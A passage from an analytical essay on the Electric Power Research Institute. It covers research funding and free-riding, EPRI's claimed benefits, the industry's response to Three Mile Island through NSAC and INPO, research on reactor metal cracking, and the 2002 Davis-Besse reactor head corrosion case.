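Some utility managers, along with state and EPRI officials, suggested replacing voluntary support with a small national charge on all electricity entering the transmission grid. No company could then undercut its rivals by refusing to fund research. According to GAO, many managers disliked the idea of any new charge but thought this one fairer than the existing system, under which some utilities and independent producers paid nothing.

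The gas industry already had a similar arrangement, in which a charge on gas in interstate pipelines funded the Gas Research Institute, EPRI's counterpart. But when competition forced a pipeline company to discount its rates, the rules let it reduce its payment to the institute. Competition could therefore reduce the revenue from even a compulsory charge if the rules allowed such exceptions.

The essay in Issues in Science and Technology went further and proposed a law requiring every company in the electricity and gas business to invest in basic technology research. A charge of 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the rate in the 1971 Senate amendment, would raise about $1 billion a year. A household using 500 kilowatt-hours a month would have paid 16.5 cents.

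Unlike the senators' proposal, the essay's would have let companies choose the research, by paying EPRI or any other nonprofit research body that met criteria in the statute. Most of the money would not have passed through the Treasury. This would have dealt with free-riding while still drawing on the industry's knowledge of its own problems, but it would have preserved the industry's influence over which questions researchers asked. A company could have moved its compulsory payment from a body that produced unwelcome findings to one that didn't. The criteria would have needed to be quite strict to prevent this.

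EPRI still depends on payments that its members can withhold.

### The claim of fifty billion dollars

EPRI's income was falling, so it had a strong reason to show that membership was a good investment. In the 1998 anniversary issue, Yeager wrote that EPRI's achievements had brought utilities and their customers benefits "conservatively estimated at over $50 billion", nearly ten times what utilities had invested. He didn't say who had made the estimate or how.

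The claimed investment looks low. The ratio implies a total of a little over $5 billion, or slightly more than $200 million a year for 25 years. Yet the budget had already reached about $220 million by 1978, and members contributed $424 million in 1994. Some of EPRI's budget may have come from other sources, which would lower the utilities' total, but then the ratio would include benefits that others had helped pay for. Achievements listed in the same issue of EPRI Journal include a solar power receiver developed with the energy department and Boeing, and a gas turbine part on which General Electric shared the cost. Yeager also didn't mention what utilities had spent on applying the results.

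It is even harder to know how much of the benefit came from EPRI. For example, in 1983 EPRI developed a pocket-sized kit that detects PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, in transformer oil. EPRI credited the kit with saving the industry more than $140 million in laboratory costs by the late 1990s. That is plausible, but EPRI would need more than 350 successes of the same size to reach $50 billion. And if somebody else would have produced a cheap test a few years later, which is possible, EPRI should get credit only for the savings in between.

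GAO told Congress that same year that no single indicator or method adequately captured the results of research. The difficulty is greatest for safety research, where the main benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. A large estimate of savings on equipment and laboratory tests would therefore be very weak evidence that EPRI had made reactors safer.

### Who may read the results

Members get much more than reports. Those in the power-quality programme can call a hotline staffed by more than 60 experts and use a website of technical documents that EPRI describes as "available from no other source". According to the description of the boiler programme, non-proprietary results may become available to the public, "for purchase or otherwise". This commits EPRI to very little, since it sets no price or date and doesn't define which results are proprietary.

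Restricting access deters free-riding, but EPRI could achieve the same thing while selling its reports to outsiders, as long as the price was higher than a member's share. In the pump example, suppose all ten owners are members paying $1 million each, and EPRI would sell the report to an outsider for $1.5 million. An owner who stayed would come out $2 million ahead, while one who left and bought the report would come out $1.5 million ahead.

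A price that deters an owner would also exclude people who were never going to join. A university metallurgist or a family living near a reactor doesn't own a pump, so neither avoids a fair share of the bill by reading the study for free. The free-riding argument justifies charging other owners, but not these readers. However, once EPRI publishes a report for them, an owner can read it too.

EPRI could partly solve this problem by letting independent researchers read a study on condition that they didn't pass it on, or by publishing it after a few years, when members would have had most of the commercial benefit. Delay would do little harm if the study described a cheaper way to test transformer oil, but it would be much harder to defend if the study reported a newly discovered crack in reactor piping.

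Open publication would also let outsiders check the work. A reader with no stake in the answer might notice an assumption that suited the funders. Members' engineers can find mistakes too, but they have less reason to question a result that saves their employers money.

Utilities pass many of their EPRI dues on to customers, which strengthens the case for making its research public. In the late 1990s Congress discussed a tax credit of at least 20 per cent for companies that supported research bodies such as EPRI. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the results would have had to be public. A state commission could reasonably set a similar condition when it lets a utility charge its customers for EPRI dues. In the Kentucky case, the Commission's staff asked the cooperative for details of the research and its expected benefits, but didn't ask for the reports themselves.

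## The response to Three Mile Island

Before 1979 the American nuclear industry and its regulator concentrated their safety work on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania began with much smaller faults.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance work at the plant's second reactor caused the pumps that fed its steam generators to shut down. Somebody had left two valves closed on the backup supply, so heat built up in the water around the core. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then stuck open. Control room instruments showed a signal to close had gone out, but not whether the valve had closed, so the operators didn't realise that cooling water was escaping. As the pressure fell, the remaining water began to boil, and pockets of steam pushed water up into the tank whose level normally showed how full the system was. The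 operators concluded the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling. An hour and forty minutes into the accident, they shut off the last of the main pumps, which were vibrating badly, and the water settled below the top of the core. About forty minutes later they closed a second valve behind the stuck one, too late to prevent severe damage. According to EPRI Journal's *Nuclear Safety After TMI* (1980), the most exposed person outside the plant probably received less than 40 millirem of radiation, compared with about 100 from natural sources in an average year.

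### An analysis centre within weeks

Within days of the accident, utility executives met trade associations and EPRI staff in Chicago and agreed that EPRI should study it. According to an article in EPRI Journal's *Stepping Up Transformer Efficiency* (1979), EPRI then set up the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center (NSAC). The center had started work by mid-April, and EPRI's Board formally approved it on 3 May.

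Floyd Culler, by then EPRI's president, kept NSAC separate from the Nuclear Power Division. He said he wanted it to move quickly and keep "an independence of view", without draining the division's resources. Utilities paid for NSAC through special contributions, with a tentative budget of $3.5 million for the rest of 1979. It started with about 30 nuclear experts and had a staff of 50 by June 1980.

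NSAC was less separate from the industry. Many of its first experts came from the Nuclear Power Division, and others were on loan from utilities and manufacturers. One project manager, James Mallay, was on loan from Babcock & Wilcox, the supplier of the Three Mile Island reactor, where he had once managed safety analysis for the company. NSAC's associate director, William Layman, had worked for seven years at General Public Utilities (GPU), the plant's owner. People with this background could quickly make sense of the plant's records, but some had ties to the companies whose work they were examining.

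Industry engineers' expertise was clearly valuable during the accident. NRC staff feared for several days that hydrogen in the reactor vessel might explode. According to EPRI Journal, the NRC's calculations showed oxygen forming in the vessel but ignored the hydrogen already there, which would combine with the oxygen as fast as it formed. The industry engineers included the hydrogen and concluded that an explosion was impossible. The chemistry supports this account, though EPRI had an obvious interest in publishing it.

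NSAC's first task was to establish what had happened. Its staff used computer records, interviews and surveys of the equipment to produce the first detailed sequence of events, then a second-by-second reconstruction. They published this work as NSAC-1 in July 1979, less than four months after the accident, and issued a major update the following March. They had already concluded in June that, for up to two hours, the operators could have prevented damage to the core by using the available water properly.

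NSAC gave data to a congressional study and to the two main government inquiries. The NRC set up one, under the attorney Mitchell Rogovin, to examine the accident and its own performance. President Carter appointed the other, usually known as the Kemeny commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College.

The utilities had asked NSAC to provide a basis for improvements, "not to place blame". This probably helped NSAC get frank answers from people at the plant, but it left the harder questions about responsibility to the government. In *The Need for Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called for fundamental changes, especially in the attitudes of the NRC and, if the companies it had studied were typical, of the industry. It found that the basic problems were with people and organisations more than equipment. The commission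 had taken more than 150 formal depositions itself, so it could use NSAC's data without relying on the industry for its conclusions.

The Kemeny commission relied on NSAC more heavily for one question. Its staff asked NSAC to work out what would have happened if the accident had continued. NSAC concluded that operators had many ways to stop it, and that even if the core had melted through the reactor vessel, reliable means existed to keep the surrounding containment building intact. Utilities badly wanted this to be true. EPRI Journal said that the commission and other analysts supported NSAC's conclusion, which is reassuring, although some of their work drew on the same data.

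### The reports that nobody fully used

American plants had to report safety-related events to the NRC, and by 1980 they were filing about 300 of these Licensee Event Reports a month. The country had about 70 operating reactors, so each produced roughly four a month, many of them about minor faults. EPRI Journal admitted that "no one was making full use" of the information. The NRC was responsible for reviewing the reports, but it was often very slow, and its findings didn't reach the industry quickly. Utilities had no review system of their own, and manufacturers looked into events only when an owner or the NRC asked.

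The Three Mile Island accident had at least two precedents. At the Beznau plant in Switzerland in 1974 and the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, a relief valve stuck open while instruments wrongly indicated that the system was full. According to EPRI Journal, operators at both plants recognised the problem early enough to prevent damage.

The Kemeny commission described an earlier accident, apparently the one at Davis-Besse, in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. A senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer noticed the mistake and saw that only luck had prevented a serious accident. In a memorandum written 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, he urged the company in the strongest terms to give operators clear instructions, but no new instructions resulted.

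To close this gap, NSAC had contractors read every event report and pick out events that mattered for safety and could happen at other plants. Its engineers then studied these in depth and sent any significant findings to the utilities concerned, often through Notepad, an electronic conferencing system. By June 1980, NSAC had screened about 1,000 reports, and Notepad had more than 130 stations at 42 utilities. Staff with a portable terminal could also connect to it from any telephone.

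The first step is probably the hardest. An event that caused no damage can easily look minor, and the screener has to imagine what might have happened if the reactor had been at higher power or the operators less alert. With 300 reports a month, there isn't much time to do that for each one.

INPO, the peer evaluator that the utilities founded soon after NSAC, provided a second check. William Lee, its chairman and the president of Duke Power, explained the arrangement in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), the transcript of a meeting on 11 March. NSAC and INPO would both review every report, and neither could dismiss one unless the other agreed. If they found a lesson, each utility would have to tell them what it had done about it, and INPO would check during its plant visits. The details were still being worked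 out, but the plan addressed the failure that the Babcock & Wilcox memorandum had exposed, which was that the engineer had understood the danger but nobody had made sure his warning reached the control rooms.

An event at the Crystal River plant in Florida tested the new system on 26 February 1980. Some of the plant's instruments and controls temporarily lost power, the reactor shut down, and about 43,000 gallons of slightly radioactive water spilled into the containment building. EPRI Journal credited the training and procedures that followed Three Mile Island with preventing damage to the fuel. Florida Power, the plant's owner, contacted NSAC and INPO that night, and they promptly sent a joint team of engineers.

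Within two weeks the team had finished a draft report, which Florida Power and other owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors were reviewing. Florida Power passed the final report on to utilities that might face a similar problem, and the NRC received a copy. This was much faster than anything that had followed the Davis-Besse event, but it depended on the cooperation of Florida Power, which had agreed to the visit and saw the findings before most of the people who might need them. Such a review can correct mistakes, but it also lets an owner soften an embarrassing finding.

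### Why evaluation went to a separate body

The industry announced its plans for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on 28 June 1979. Chauncey Starr, EPRI's first president and by then its vice chairman, drew up the basic plan with help from EPRI staff and advice from the navy's nuclear programme, NASA and airline safety experts. INPO nevertheless had its own board, its own headquarters in Atlanta and its own budget, which was $11 million for 1980. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

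EPRI's late 1979 article *Industry response to Three Mile Island* describes NSAC and INPO as independent institutions, with NSAC responsible for technical design and INPO for how utilities operated their plants. Wilkinson gave the NRC a good reason for this division. After visiting ten sites, he found that people across the industry already knew about technical faults such as cracking pipes, but that plants shared much less information about operations. If he was right, the industry already shared technical knowledge reasonably well but needed people with a different kind of experience to improve operations.

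Evaluating members also requires a different relationship with them than doing research for them. A utility can read a study of a relief valve without feeling accused, but an evaluation may lead its chief executive to conclude that the plant's managers are at fault. EPRI depended on its members for voluntary payments and access to their plants, and grading them would have put both at risk. INPO faced the same danger, but its members had joined knowing that evaluation was its main job.

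INPO planned to send teams of six to eight people to a plant for one or two weeks to examine its management, training, maintenance, procedures and emergency preparations. Some team members would be on loan from other utilities and could take home what they learned. The teams would compare each plant with "benchmarks of excellence" based on the best practice in the industry, which were deliberately more demanding than a minimum standard. Lee told the commissioners that the industry had learned it had been wrong to equate safety with compliance.

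INPO's dues were low compared with the cost of an accident. A utility received one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor, and it paid about $39,000 per point. A utility with one site and two reactors, such as the owner of Three Mile Island, would therefore have paid about $117,000 for the year. Replacement power cost nearly $1 million a day while both reactors there were out of service, so a year's dues would have covered less than three hours of it.

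Free-riding doesn't seem to have been much of a problem for INPO. By March 1980, 54 of the 64 eligible utilities had paid and none had refused, and by June every nuclear utility was a member. They had seen from the accident how much one company's mistakes could hurt the others. The NRC had ordered all Babcock & Wilcox reactors to shut down for modifications, and it had stopped licensing new plants. EPRI Journal counted 16 cancelled nuclear projects within about a year, although it acknowledged that slower demand growth and difficulty raising money had contributed.

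The founders had also hoped to link INPO to a new industry insurance pool that would pay for replacement power after an accident. A utility with a poor evaluation might then have lost its coverage. Citing antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, lawyers advised against requiring insurance buyers to join INPO. By March 1980 Lee expected some link to develop later, but he thought utilities would follow INPO's recommendations anyway, since ignoring them could make it harder to raise money.

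Outsiders' access to the evaluations was less certain. Wilkinson told the commissioners that the written results would be "part of the public record". Later in the meeting Lee corrected him, saying that INPO would report to the utility, which would decide whether to publish. Every utility Lee had spoken to planned to publish, although none had yet received a bad report.

INPO's founders also hoped the NRC might eventually rely on their work. Lee suggested that if INPO proved effective, the NRC could check INPO itself and accept its accreditation on human factors, much as it already accepted the engineering profession's code for pressure vessels. Commissioner Peter Bradford doubted it would be that simple, because two ways of running a control room, unlike two emissions limits, may differ without one being stricter.

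### Ranking the regulator's list

The utilities also gave NSAC the job of responding to the NRC's actions, especially those that affected many plants. This job was harder to reconcile with safety analysis. EPRI Journal described evaluating and commenting on new regulations as perhaps one of NSAC's most important functions and predicted that it would take up a growing share of the centre's time.

About nine months after the accident, the NRC issued a draft action plan with more than 200 proposed safety requirements. The plan set short deadlines and didn't indicate which requirements mattered most. When the NRC asked the industry how to set priorities, NSAC worked with utilities, reactor suppliers, consultants and two trade associations, the Atomic Industrial Forum and the Edison Electric Institute, to develop a way to rank the requirements. The group considered how much each one would improve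 safety, whether it might have harmful side effects, whether another measure already served the same purpose, and whether plants had the time and resources to meet it. The group presented the results to the NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

There was a good safety argument for this. A plant has a limited number of engineers, and if they spend months on a minor change, a more important one has to wait. The Kemeny commission had warned that voluminous and complex regulations could harm safety because complying with them took so much effort. According to EPRI Journal, the advisory committee and the NRC's commissioners also criticised the draft for failing to separate important tasks from unimportant ones.

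But the new changes could also cost the utilities up to $3.5 billion in modifications and up to $32 billion in replacement power while plants were idle or late in starting up, according to an EPRI Journal estimate. A low ranking gave the industry a reason to ask the NRC to delay a requirement or drop it. Answering an invitation to suggest priorities was not quite the negotiation that EPRI's "cardinal principle" ruled out, but it came fairly close because two trade associations helped produce the ranking.

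NSAC's other dealings with the NRC included work that eased a safety concern and work that helped the agency enforce a requirement. Both could have been good engineering. When NRC staff worried that a steam pipe might suddenly break in two and damage electrical equipment, NSAC and the Atomic Industrial Forum organised a workshop. NSAC and EPRI presented data showing that pipes built to current specifications would either survive or leak slowly enough for operators to shut the reactor down. When the NRC ordered tests of relief and safety valves, NSAC helped plan them, and the Nuclear Power Division carried them out with utilities and manufacturers.

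The way EPRI's leaders mixed analysis with reassurance is harder to defend. In the summer of 1979, before NSAC had finished investigating the causes, Culler warned against inventing "real solutions to imaginary problems" and said that validating nuclear safety was essential to preserving the nuclear option. In March 1980 NSAC's director, Edwin Zebroski, went to the White House with the president of the Atomic Industrial Forum and three utility leaders to deliver a report on the industry's progress. One of the report's main themes was that the accident had been serious but not highly dangerous.

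NSAC could have estimated how much each requirement would improve safety and left the trade associations to argue about deadlines and costs. The NRC would then have had more reason to trust NSAC's estimates, both in 1980 and in later disputes over NRC rules.

### How much of the core melted

In June 1980, EPRI Journal judged that in the hottest parts of the core some metal had melted, including some of the cladding, the tubes that hold the uranium fuel. It expected that some fuel had dissolved in the molten cladding, and concluded that "in this limited sense, there probably was localized fuel melting". Later examinations found much more extensive damage.

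In February 1985, scientists announced that some of the fuel had melted, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported. Uranium fuel melts at a little over 5,000°F. Earlier examinations had indicated a maximum temperature of 4,700°F, but rubble from the core showed that temperatures had reached about 5,100°F. About a year later, Donald McPherson of the US Department of Energy gave the NRC a much higher estimate of the damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *70% of TMI Core Melted in Accident, Scientist Estimates*. The industry's current account is the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

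| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June 1980 | EPRI Journal | Probably localised melting, with some fuel dissolved in molten cladding |
| February 1985 | Scientists examining the core | Some fuel melted |
| About March 1986 | Department of Energy | 5 to 10 per cent of the fuel melted, and perhaps 60 per cent more began to liquefy |
| Current | Nuclear Energy Institute | About half of the fuel melted, and all of it was damaged |

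The later figures differ partly because people define melting differently. McPherson's 5 to 10 per cent was fuel that got hot enough to melt by itself, while the larger share began to liquefy at about 3,050°F, far below the melting point of pure uranium fuel. That low temperature suggests that the fuel was dissolving in other core materials, as EPRI had expected. EPRI had apparently identified an important part of the process but greatly underestimated its extent.

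Others also underestimated how much of the core had melted. The Los Angeles Times reported that studies before 1985 had indicated that only metal parts melted. The Rogovin report, from the NRC's own inquiry, said in January 1980 that a substantial part of the fuel would have melted within another 30 to 60 minutes if the operators had not closed the second valve, which implies that the investigators thought this hadn't happened. EPRI's low estimate is therefore poor evidence that utilities had influenced its analysis, since the NRC's investigators seem to have made a similar one.

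EPRI's confidence in its understanding of the accident is open to criticism. The editor of EPRI Journal opened the June 1980 issue by declaring that the accident was "now fully understood". Another article in the same issue said that nobody yet knew the extent of the damage to the core and that cleanup inside the containment building hadn't begun. The magazine also said that without water, it would take dozens of hours for the core and vessel to melt and for the molten fuel possibly to penetrate the concrete floor. It said the accident had confirmed these delays "as far as it went". But about half of the fuel had melted before the operators restored the flow of coolant, about 16 hours after the accident began. The accident had therefore gone much further than EPRI realised, although this doesn't disprove the estimate for the whole sequence.

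EPRI was right that the vessel was probably intact. The conference paper *TMI (Three Mile Island)-2 defueling conditions and summary of research findings* states that molten material threatened the vessel's integrity but did not breach it. The containment building also survived. The discovery of melted fuel did not contradict EPRI's main conclusion about public health, but it undermined the claim that the operators had been a long way from a meltdown.

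EPRI took part in the research that corrected its estimate. Its Nuclear Power Division planned and coordinated data collection during the cleanup, and EPRI joined GPU, the NRC and the Department of Energy in a programme that published technical findings under all four names. One of the programme's reports, *Three Mile Island Unit-2 Core Status Summary* (Croucher, 1981), brought together what researchers knew about the core so that engineers could design tools to remove it.

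The federal government did much of the decisive work. A contractor, EG&G Idaho, reported the melted fuel in 1985, and the Department of Energy examined core material at its Idaho laboratory. An official told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the department had requested $12 million for its Three Mile Island programme in fiscal year 1987 and planned to spend another $8 million the following year. GPU's nuclear subsidiary, which ran the plant, refused to estimate how much of the core had melted.

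## Research on cracking reactor metal, and the Davis-Besse failure

While NSAC studied accidents, EPRI's Nuclear Power Division studied the cracking of reactor metal, which develops more slowly. The case for pooled research is strongest here because so many plants use the same alloys.

Many of these faults come from stress corrosion cracking, which requires tensile stress (a pull on the metal), a susceptible alloy and a corrosive environment together. The pull may come from water pressure or from stress left in the metal by welding or bending. It opens the tip of a tiny crack, the water corrodes the fresh metal there, and the crack advances. The rest of the surface may hardly corrode, so a part can look sound until it leaks. Engineers can prevent or slow the cracking by removing any one of the three conditions.

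### Two owners groups

The steam generators of a pressurised water reactor contain thousands of thin tubes. Hot water from the reactor flows inside them and boils the water outside. When a tube deteriorates too far, the plant plugs it, which prevents a leak but leaves less surface to transfer heat. Millett and Welty write in *Review of EPRI's Steam Generator R&D Program* that manufacturers designed the generators to last up to 40 years, but by the mid-1970s many plants were plugging tubes far too quickly for the generators to last that long. In 1977 the owners formed the Steam Generator Owners Group, and EPRI ran the group's research under the owners' direction.

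At first the main fault was denting. Manufacturers had used carbon steel for the plates that held the tubes, which EPRI Journal (1981) called a false economy. The steel corroded into magnetite, a bulky iron oxide that filled the narrow gap around each tube and squeezed it, adding stress that could crack it. Beineke, Morgan and colleagues (1981), in *Tests of Isothermal Soaking Procedures for Limiting Tube Denting*, studied whether holding a generator at a steady temperature would limit denting. They worked at Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer, for EPRI and the owners group. The lasting remedies were purer water, fewer copper parts in the system that fed the generators, and redesigned support plates.

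Denting accounted for over 80 per cent of tube repairs when the group formed and less than 4 per cent by the end of 1982, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The share may have fallen partly because other repairs increased. Some plants had also begun to replace their generators, including Surry 2 in Virginia in 1980.

Stress corrosion cracking then became the larger problem, mostly in tubes of a nickel alloy called Alloy 600. Plants reduced the stress by heating the tubes or bombarding their surfaces with small shot. They also changed the water chemistry, and some ran the reactor slightly cooler. Replacement steam generators used better alloys, and by 2000 no plant had reported corrosion in heat-treated tubes of the newer Alloy 690, in use since 1989. But new generators cost $100 million to $200 million per plant, so owners of older ones wanted a cheaper treatment.

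Some of the cheaper treatments were disappointing. Millett and Welty reported in about 1997 that about 30 per cent of American pressurised water reactors were adding boric acid to the water outside the tubes. This had worked well in the laboratory, but operating plants showed only a small average benefit. Titanium compounds also worked in the laboratory, provided the gaps around the tubes were open. But when researchers cut up part of a retired generator from Ringhals in Sweden, they found that the titanium hadn't got into the gap. To its credit, the programme reported this in its own review.

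Boiling water reactors had similar cracking in the stainless steel pipes that recirculate water through the core. In 1979, 24 utilities backed an owners group to deal with it. The standard remedies for such cracking again address the three conditions: heat treatment that leaves the inside of the pipe in compression, steel with less carbon, and hydrogen added to the water to reduce its oxygen. EPRI Journal's *A Special 25th Anniversary Issue* (1998) claims that by the mid-1980s, remedies developed by EPRI had cut the generating capacity lost to this cracking by a factor of ten.

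The magazine doesn't give the losses before and after or the years it compared, and no independent study seems to have confirmed the figure. The choice of years could matter a good deal, because steam generator corrosion in pressurised water reactors reduced capacity by more than 5 per cent on average but by nearly 8 per cent in 1982. A comparison starting that year would make any remedy look more effective than it was. Losses declined through 1996 even as the plants aged, which supports the broader claim that the research helped. But those figures come from a review of EPRI's programme, and the magazine's figures on tube repairs come from EPRI's database. A better test would compare plants that adopted a remedy early with similar plants that adopted it late.

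### Proving an inspection method

Owners also need to know whether an inspector can find a crack before it leaks. In 1980 EPRI opened a centre near Charlotte, North Carolina, for nondestructive evaluation, or examining a part without cutting it open, for instance with ultrasound or electrical currents. The centre trains people to use these methods and demonstrates them on full-size plant components, because a method that works on a small flat plate may fail on the curves, welds and awkward corners of a real nozzle.

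In a basic test of this kind, inspectors examine parts without knowing where the flaws are. The testers then count the cracks the inspectors missed, check how accurately they measured the rest, and note any cracks they reported in sound metal. The test needs many samples. An inspector who normally finds 90 per cent of cracks would find five out of five about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so a perfect score on five proves little. The same inspector would find 29 out of 29 less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹), so that result is fairly strong evidence of a detection rate above 90 per cent. Few owners would want to buy their own dozens of realistically cracked parts, which helps explain the $20 million collection that EPRI keeps for its members.

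Steam generators allow a more direct check, because a plant can pull out a damaged tube and examine it in a laboratory. Pulling tubes is slow and expensive, but owners could pull fewer by using EPRI's database to compare inspection signals with actual damage. By 2000, it covered more than 1,600 pulled tubes.

### What industry research knew before Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, later showed that shared knowledge can achieve little if a plant doesn't use it. The lid of its reactor vessel, known as the head, was a dome of carbon steel 6.63 inches thick with a thin stainless steel lining. A head of this design has about 69 nozzles for the control rods, made of the same Alloy 600 as the troublesome tubes. The reactor's water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks,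 it flashes to steam and leaves the acid behind. The acid does little harm to hot steel as dry crystals but can eat through it quickly when wet.

The NRC's 2002 *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes how much the industry already knew. In 1987 the owners of two other American reactors reported that boric acid had damaged the reactor heads. In 1991 a leaking crack was found in a head nozzle at the French plant Bugey 3. Two years later the owners groups for pressurised water reactors assessed the danger for the NRC and concluded that the cracks would run along a nozzle, where they were unlikely to break it off, and that operators would notice any leak well before the head became unsafe. The NRC largely agreed but reserved judgement on cracks running around a nozzle.

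| What the industry expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Plants would find leaks by looking for boric acid | Davis-Besse could inspect only 50 to 60 per cent of its head in 1996, and deposits later hid some nozzles |
| Owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors would repair leaking joints above the head and clean it at each refuelling | Davis-Besse postponed some repairs and restarted with deposits still on the head |
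| Corrosion would take six years to use up the head's safety margin | Tests showed that a boric acid solution could remove about 4 inches of steel a year |
| Cracks around a nozzle were improbable | Oconee 3 in South Carolina found several in 2001 |

At the worst-case rate of 4 inches a year, acid would eat through a head of this thickness in about 20 months, less than the two years between refuellings at Davis-Besse. That made the six-year estimate look very optimistic.

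EPRI's contribution was more useful than the reassurance from the owners groups. In April 1995 it published a guidebook on boric acid corrosion, which included ways to detect leaks of less than 0.1 gallons a minute. Revision 1 of the guidebook reported tests from the early 1990s in which the steel corroded rapidly below the surface of the head, where an inspector might not see the damage. It is unclear how much of this information was in the 1995 edition.

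After the discovery at Oconee, EPRI's Materials Reliability Project also led the industry's work to rank plants by their likelihood of similar cracking, based on operating time and temperature. Babcock & Wilcox reactors, including Davis-Besse, had the hottest heads and ranked as highly susceptible. By the end of November 2001, inspections had found cracked nozzles at all the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and all but one of those reactors had cracks running around a nozzle.

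The ranking was much less reliable for individual plants elsewhere. One plant had three cracked nozzles even though the model placed it the equivalent of 14.3 years of full-power operation behind Oconee. French regulators had decided that such models couldn't make credible predictions, because too much depended on hidden stresses and small differences in manufacture. The ranking also predicted only cracks in the nozzles, so it gave no direct warning of a hole in the reactor vessel head.

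The *Root Cause Analysis Report* on the damage labels its chart of corrosion rates from EPRI's experiments as proprietary, so outsiders couldn't easily check that evidence.

### What the owner did

Davis-Besse had most of the warning signs in EPRI's guidebook. One was that the coolers that circulate air inside the containment building performed poorly. Boric acid kept fouling them, and staff cleaned them in November 1998 and another 27 times by May 2001. Another was a high reading for airborne particles, and the filters on the plant's radiation monitors kept clogging. Staff worked hard on these symptoms but never found the leak that caused them.

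Workers at Davis-Besse inspected the reactor head through small holes around its edge, using a camera on a pole. In 2000 the camera got stuck in the deposits, and the people operating it talked of "mountains" of boron. Many of the deposits were reddish brown, a sign of corroding steel. Workers washed the head but removed the equipment after one day, partly to keep to the schedule, and left deposits near the centre. The plant had first proposed larger access openings in 1990. It cancelled the proposal in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times.

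Some of the staff also didn't know what the research said. One engineer told the NRC task force that he had never read the owners group's 1993 report. A plant that cuts its engineering staff can still pay for research, but fewer people have time to read it. Between 1991 and 2001, the number of engineers at Davis-Besse fell from 218 to 123, and the engineering budget fell by almost 60 per cent after inflation.

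Ignorance only partly explains why the plant didn't find the damage sooner. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer gave a presentation at an EPRI workshop on how boric acid had corroded the fasteners on one of the plant's valves in 1998. One lesson was that staff had failed to recognise red or brown deposits as a sign of major metal loss. The final slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" The task force thought the lessons from the 1998 case should have led the plant to the damaged head by the spring of 2000 at the latest.

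### What the NRC allowed

After Oconee, the NRC issued a bulletin that called for the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) describes these inspections as mandatory, but the task force's report, written much closer to the event, describes them as recommended. The difference matters because FirstEnergy, Davis-Besse's owner, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in the spring, and the NRC would have had to issue an order to stop the reactor in December.

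The NRC started to prepare an order to shut down Davis-Besse, and its staff thought there was a high likelihood of cracks at the plant. But FirstEnergy sent more information, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002. In return, FirstEnergy agreed to lower the temperature of the reactor vessel head and examine every nozzle with a method that could detect cracks inside the metal. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, argues that the agency set aside the considered judgement of its own staff.

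In early March, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways because the steel that should have held it was gone. They found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went all the way through the carbon steel. Only the lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back the reactor's water, and it was not designed to do that. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems.

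FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to defer a criminal prosecution and admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false representations to keep the plant running past December 2001. Two men were later convicted of concealing a material fact and making false statements, and a third was acquitted. Both convicted men appealed.

Despite the deception, the NRC was also partly at fault. Its staff doubted FirstEnergy's account of past inspections but didn't examine the records or videotapes for themselves. The NRC never used its inspection procedure for boric acid programmes at Davis-Besse, and it cancelled the procedure in 2001. Its senior inspector at the plant learned about the deposits in 2000 but didn't tell his supervisor.

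The extra 47 days of operation were probably less important than these earlier failures. Even at 4 inches a year, acid would have removed only about half an inch of steel in that time, and the task force thought the cavity had taken several years to form. The reactor was probably already in serious danger by December 2001.

### Knowledge without authority

EPRI could publish a guidebook and hold a workshop, but it could not make Davis-Besse clean its reactor head. No one else reliably checked that the plant had done so. The Babcock & Wilcox owners group made commitments to the NRC on its members' behalf but never reviewed whether the members kept them. Its former chairman said that each utility's representative was expected to do that. The NRC often accepted the group's answers in place of separate ones from each plant. INPO had also issued 18 documents on the subject, most of them about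 how corrosive boric acid is.

French authorities had much the same knowledge as the NRC but required more of their plants. After Bugey, they required plants to remove the insulation and look at the head during every refuelling, and to run electrical tests that could find cracks before a leak began. The tests became expensive enough that operators often preferred to buy a new head. American companies and the NRC treated much of the foreign evidence as inapplicable, partly because nozzles in American plants had been made differently. In 1996 the Nuclear Energy Institute called nozzle cracking primarily an economic issue. The NRC disagreed, but it didn't require inspections like the French ones.

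EPRI's warnings were good, but the owners groups had also given plants a reason not to worry, which cost less to act on. So the case doesn't show that one plant ignored an industry that had all the right answers.

After the Davis-Besse failure, the NRC ordered owners of susceptible plants to inspect the surface of the reactor vessel head and to use methods that could find cracks in the nozzles before they leaked. It then worked with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to add long-term inspection requirements to the society's engineering code. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations. Davis-Besse stayed shut for about two years, and its owner had to pay for annual outside assessments for five years after that.

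The industry also adopted a materials initiative in 2003 under a guideline known as NEI 03-08, which classes some of the guidance from EPRI's materials programmes as mandatory. Utilities have agreed among themselves to follow that guidance, which gives it more force than the 1995 guidebook had, but only the NRC can shut down a plant that ignores it.

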